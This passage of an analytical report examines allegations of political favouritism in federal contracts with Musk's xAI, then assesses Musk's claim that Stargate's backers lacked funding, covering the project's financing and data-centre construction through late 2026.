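Senator Elizabeth Warren's first letter, from September 2025, contains the main evidence of favour in the Pentagon award. It cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months. Analysts also thought xAI lacked the track record that usually leads to such contracts.

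The identical ceilings are a weaker answer to this than they first appear, because Warren's complaint was that xAI did not deserve to be among the four companies. The Pentagon could reply that it wanted several suppliers and that few American companies were building models of this kind, which would be a sensible reason to add xAI, even late.

The timing is a stronger argument for the administration, since the Pentagon award came only weeks after Trump's quarrel with Musk. That argument is weaker for the OneGov deal, because by September Musk was thanking Trump in GSA's press release. Musk's departure from government on May 30 also does not rule out earlier help. The Pentagon announced its award about six weeks later, and work on it probably began before he left, so Warren's question about his contacts with officials while he was in government still matters.

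Critics also point to the overlap between DOGE and GSA. According to The Verge, the New York Times identified Thomas Shedd, who led GSA's technology arm, as an ally of DOGE. DOGE staff had also reportedly promoted Grok in other agencies. This shows that Musk had sympathisers in useful positions, but it is weak evidence of favour because nothing public ties Shedd to the decision to list Grok.

Public Citizen has organised three coalition letters asking the White House budget office to stop federal use of Grok. The groups argue that Grok breaks the administration's own rules, which require AI models to be free of ideological bias. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen accused the administration of "political favoritism for Elon Musk" in the group's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

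GSA has said that it treats every company equally and tests every model. It made the first claim before the White House email leaked, and Gruenbaum's later statement about established procedures did not explain the email. The budget office could settle part of the argument by publishing its own reviews. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), Public Citizen asked for these reviews and said it knew of none released as of July 2026.

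The email is therefore the strongest evidence of favour, but it supports a fairly narrow charge. Someone at the White House intervened to get xAI's products back on sale, and no similar intervention is known for its competitors. Musk had by then been out of government for almost three months, so the email is not evidence that he broke the conflict-of-interest statute. The intervention gave xAI access that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had, but it could not make agencies use Grok, and most have not. The 42-cent price expires in March 2027, and what agencies are willing to pay after that will be a better test of Grok's merit than the deals so far.

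## Was Musk right that Stargate lacked the money?

Musk was right that Stargate's backers did not have the money when they announced the project. They have since raised much of it, largely by borrowing and selling shares, and by November 2026 one large data centre was running in Texas. But the joint company they presented at the White House reportedly never hired anyone, and most of the other sites are not due to be finished until late 2028.

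### What the backers promised

SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centres for OpenAI and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, the Japanese investment group run by Masayoshi Son, was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for the operations. The other shareholders were Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. The partners were still finalising "definitive agreements".

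Trump said Stargate would invest "$500 billion at least" (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025). At the same event, Son called that sum a goal.

The government put in no money. Trump offered emergency declarations and promised to make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own sites. He could take little credit for the first site, in Abilene, Texas, where construction began in the second quarter of 2024, before his election. Larry Ellison of Oracle said at the event that ten buildings were already under construction there.

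### Musk's posts and the replies

Within hours Musk wrote on X, "They don't actually have the money", and then, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." He did not name his source. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the claim about SoftBank "wrong, as you surely know", according to NBC DFW's *Musk undercuts Trump on Stargate AI investment announcement*. SoftBank declined to comment.

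Altman also invited Musk to visit the Texas site and hoped he would put the country ahead of his companies. Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*). Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, a Stargate technology partner, said, "I'm good for my $80 billion." The $80 billion was Microsoft's own data-centre budget, so it had no bearing on SoftBank's funding.

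When asked whether Stargate's backers had the money, Trump said "I don't know if they do", according to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. He added that they were very rich people and that he hoped they did.

None of these replies showed that SoftBank had the money. Altman's building site was evidence only that somebody was building data centres. The quarrel mixed up three claims: that the cash was in hand in January 2025, that the backers could raise it, and that the data centres would be built. Musk literally denied only the first, but it was natural to take him to mean that the whole project was hollow.

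### How such a project is paid for

Nobody builds data centres on this scale out of a bank account. The money normally comes from two places, and a customer's promise makes it possible to raise:

- **Equity** is money that the owners put in. They lose it first if the project fails and keep the profits if it succeeds.
- **Debt** is money from banks and bond investors, who expect repayment with interest however well the project does.
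- **A customer commitment** is usually a long lease on the finished building. It may bring in no cash at the start, but lenders will lend against it because the rent will repay them.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and wants to build a $40 billion campus. If a reliable tenant signs a long lease, lenders may put up the other $30 billion in stages as the buildings rise. The developer can then finish the campus without ever having $40 billion in cash. So it may be normal for backers to lack the full sum when they announce a project, provided they have enough equity to start and a tenant whom lenders trust.

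OpenAI was not such a tenant, because it was losing a lot of money. A company with better credit, such as Oracle, could instead sign the lease and rent the capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI had used that arrangement before, and it made borrowing much cheaper, according to Longport's *A year after the White House press conference, OpenAI's $500 billion "Stargate*. However, Oracle still owes the rent if OpenAI cannot pay.

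### The cash in January 2025

The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put $19 billion into Stargate, and Oracle and MGX a combined $7 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics. That left $55 billion of the first $100 billion to raise, much of it through debt. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the Financial Times gave a lower figure for SoftBank and OpenAI, about $15 billion each.

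SoftBank had about $25 billion in cash at the end of September 2024, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025). That would have covered its own share but was only about a quarter of $100 billion. SoftBank could also borrow against its stake of about 90% in the chip designer Arm, worth roughly $144 billion on paper. OpenAI was in a weaker position because it had raised only about $20 billion in its history, some of it in cloud credits. It would have had to raise most of its $19 billion share from new investors or lenders.

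An unnamed source told the Financial Times that week that the backers "don't have the money committed" and had not worked out the financing, Tangermann reported for Futurism. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis called scepticism like Musk's "deserved" in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*. But another unnamed person, who knew the project, told CNBC that Musk's post about SoftBank was "far off base".

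Musk's general statement holds up, but his $10 billion figure is harder to judge. He was wrong by a wide margin if "secured" meant cash that SoftBank owned, but he may well have been right if it meant money formally committed to Stargate. The same word had caused him legal trouble in 2018, when he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The securities regulator accused him of fraud, and he settled by paying $20 million and giving up the chairmanship.

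### Raising the money

By November 2026, SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13% of the company, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026). If Musk meant that SoftBank could not find large sums of money, he was wrong.

SoftBank borrowed heavily to do it. In September 2026 it took out a two-year, $11.87 billion loan from around 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Banks were warier of lending against OpenAI's shares. A $10 billion loan backed by those shares stalled, and SoftBank reopened talks in July by offering its own guarantee, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026).

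However, the $64.6 billion bought shares in OpenAI, so it reaches the data centres only as OpenAI pays for computing. SoftBank is also building data centres for OpenAI to rent. If OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank could lose the value of its shares, some of its ability to borrow and a major tenant at once.

The joint company fared much worse than SoftBank's fundraising. More than a year after the White House event, it had no staff and was developing no data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which summarised a report in The Information. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build data centres itself, but lenders would not finance billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and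 made a separate deal with each.

The account comes from three unnamed people, and the companies declined to comment. But it fits the public record fairly well, since OpenAI's later sites come from deals with either Oracle or SoftBank. By this account, some lenders in 2025 had doubts much like Musk's, although theirs were about OpenAI.

In September 2025, the partners announced five more sites, said that planned investment had passed $400 billion over three years, and saw "a clear path" to securing all $500 billion by the end of the year (SoftBank, 2025). According to The Information, OpenAI missed its target for the capacity it wanted from Oracle and SoftBank by that date. It bought more computing from Amazon and Google instead.

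Oracle, which is to own the hardware at five of the seven American sites, also faced investors who doubted it could pay. On November 20, 2026, it said it had secured all the funding for its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* that Oracle had just raised about $10 billion in stock and $10 billion in debt. Oracle was trying to calm the market and spoke only about its own contract. Its statement implies that the funding was incomplete until that month, 22 months after Musk's posts.

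OpenAI's credit still seems to be a problem for the largest projects. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly considering whether to guarantee a $250 billion loan for a new OpenAI campus (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus*, 2026). Lenders would not need that guarantee if they trusted OpenAI to pay its rent.

### Building the data centres

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres with satellite images, counted seven American sites in April in its survey *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Their planned capacity totalled more than 9 gigawatts, nearly as much as New York City's peak electricity demand. As of the latest updates, only the Abilene site was running.

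| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Running (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Construction well under way (October 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction, nothing running (June 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction, nothing running (July 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundation work (February 2026) |
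| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundation work (March 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Some land cleared (February 2026) |

Abilene was running at about 300 megawatts in April 2026, by Epoch AI's corrected estimate. By November its computers alone could draw 824 megawatts, and the site had cost about $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The partners have also spent money on unfinished sites, so their total spending is higher. But nearly two years after the announcement, Abilene is the only Stargate campus in operation, and it accounts for less than a third of the $100 billion they were to start deploying immediately.

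OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to about 2 gigawatts and chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the neighbouring site, so at least one rich company still thought the location worth paying for.

Electricity has become as much of an obstacle as money. Several sites are to run on their own gas plants, which Trump promised to make easy. Gas supply problems could delay the New Mexico site by a year or two, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). The Shackelford County site got a permit for a large enough gas plant only in November 2026, as Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter. Local opposition is also a risk, and Lordstown has banned further data centres.

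Even so, OpenAI's plans keep growing. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). That is more than the seven earlier sites combined. The backers may still reach $500 billion, but doing so by January 2029 depends on several very large sites opening roughly on time.

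### Musk's interest

Musk had several reasons to want Stargate to fail. He owned xAI, was suing OpenAI, and had been on bad terms with Altman for years. Trump attributed Musk's posts to that animosity, saying, "He hates one of the people in the deal." It was unusual for a presidential adviser to attack a project the president had endorsed the day before, and the posts reportedly infuriated Trump's staff.

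According to the financial news site BeBeez, Oracle had been in talks to use the Abilene site for xAI before Musk decided to build in Memphis. Musk therefore had good reason to know that the site was real, which lends some support to Altman's "as you surely know". Musk's company now runs Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known data centre in the world by power supply for computing, at 1,246 megawatts.

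These motives are a good reason to check Musk's claim, especially as he would not name his source, but they don't make it false. SoftBank had $25 billion in the bank regardless of who pointed it out, and a competitor often has the most reason to look. Altman had just as strong an interest in saying that the money was there.

Musk's motives matter more than whether he was right for judging how he used his government position. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that he had tried to get xAI included in a deal for OpenAI to build a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the matter said he told officials at G42, the Emirati AI company involved, that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included xAI. The White House reviewed the terms after he complained, and the deal went ahead without xAI.

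If that account is accurate, it is more serious than the posts about Stargate, because anyone could check what Musk wrote about SoftBank, while the Emiratis could not easily tell whether he spoke for Trump. It would also come closer to what the conflict-of-interest statute covers, since approval of one particular deal is much more specific than general AI policy. But the account depends on unnamed sources and does not make clear whether Musk was acting as an official or only as xAI's owner.
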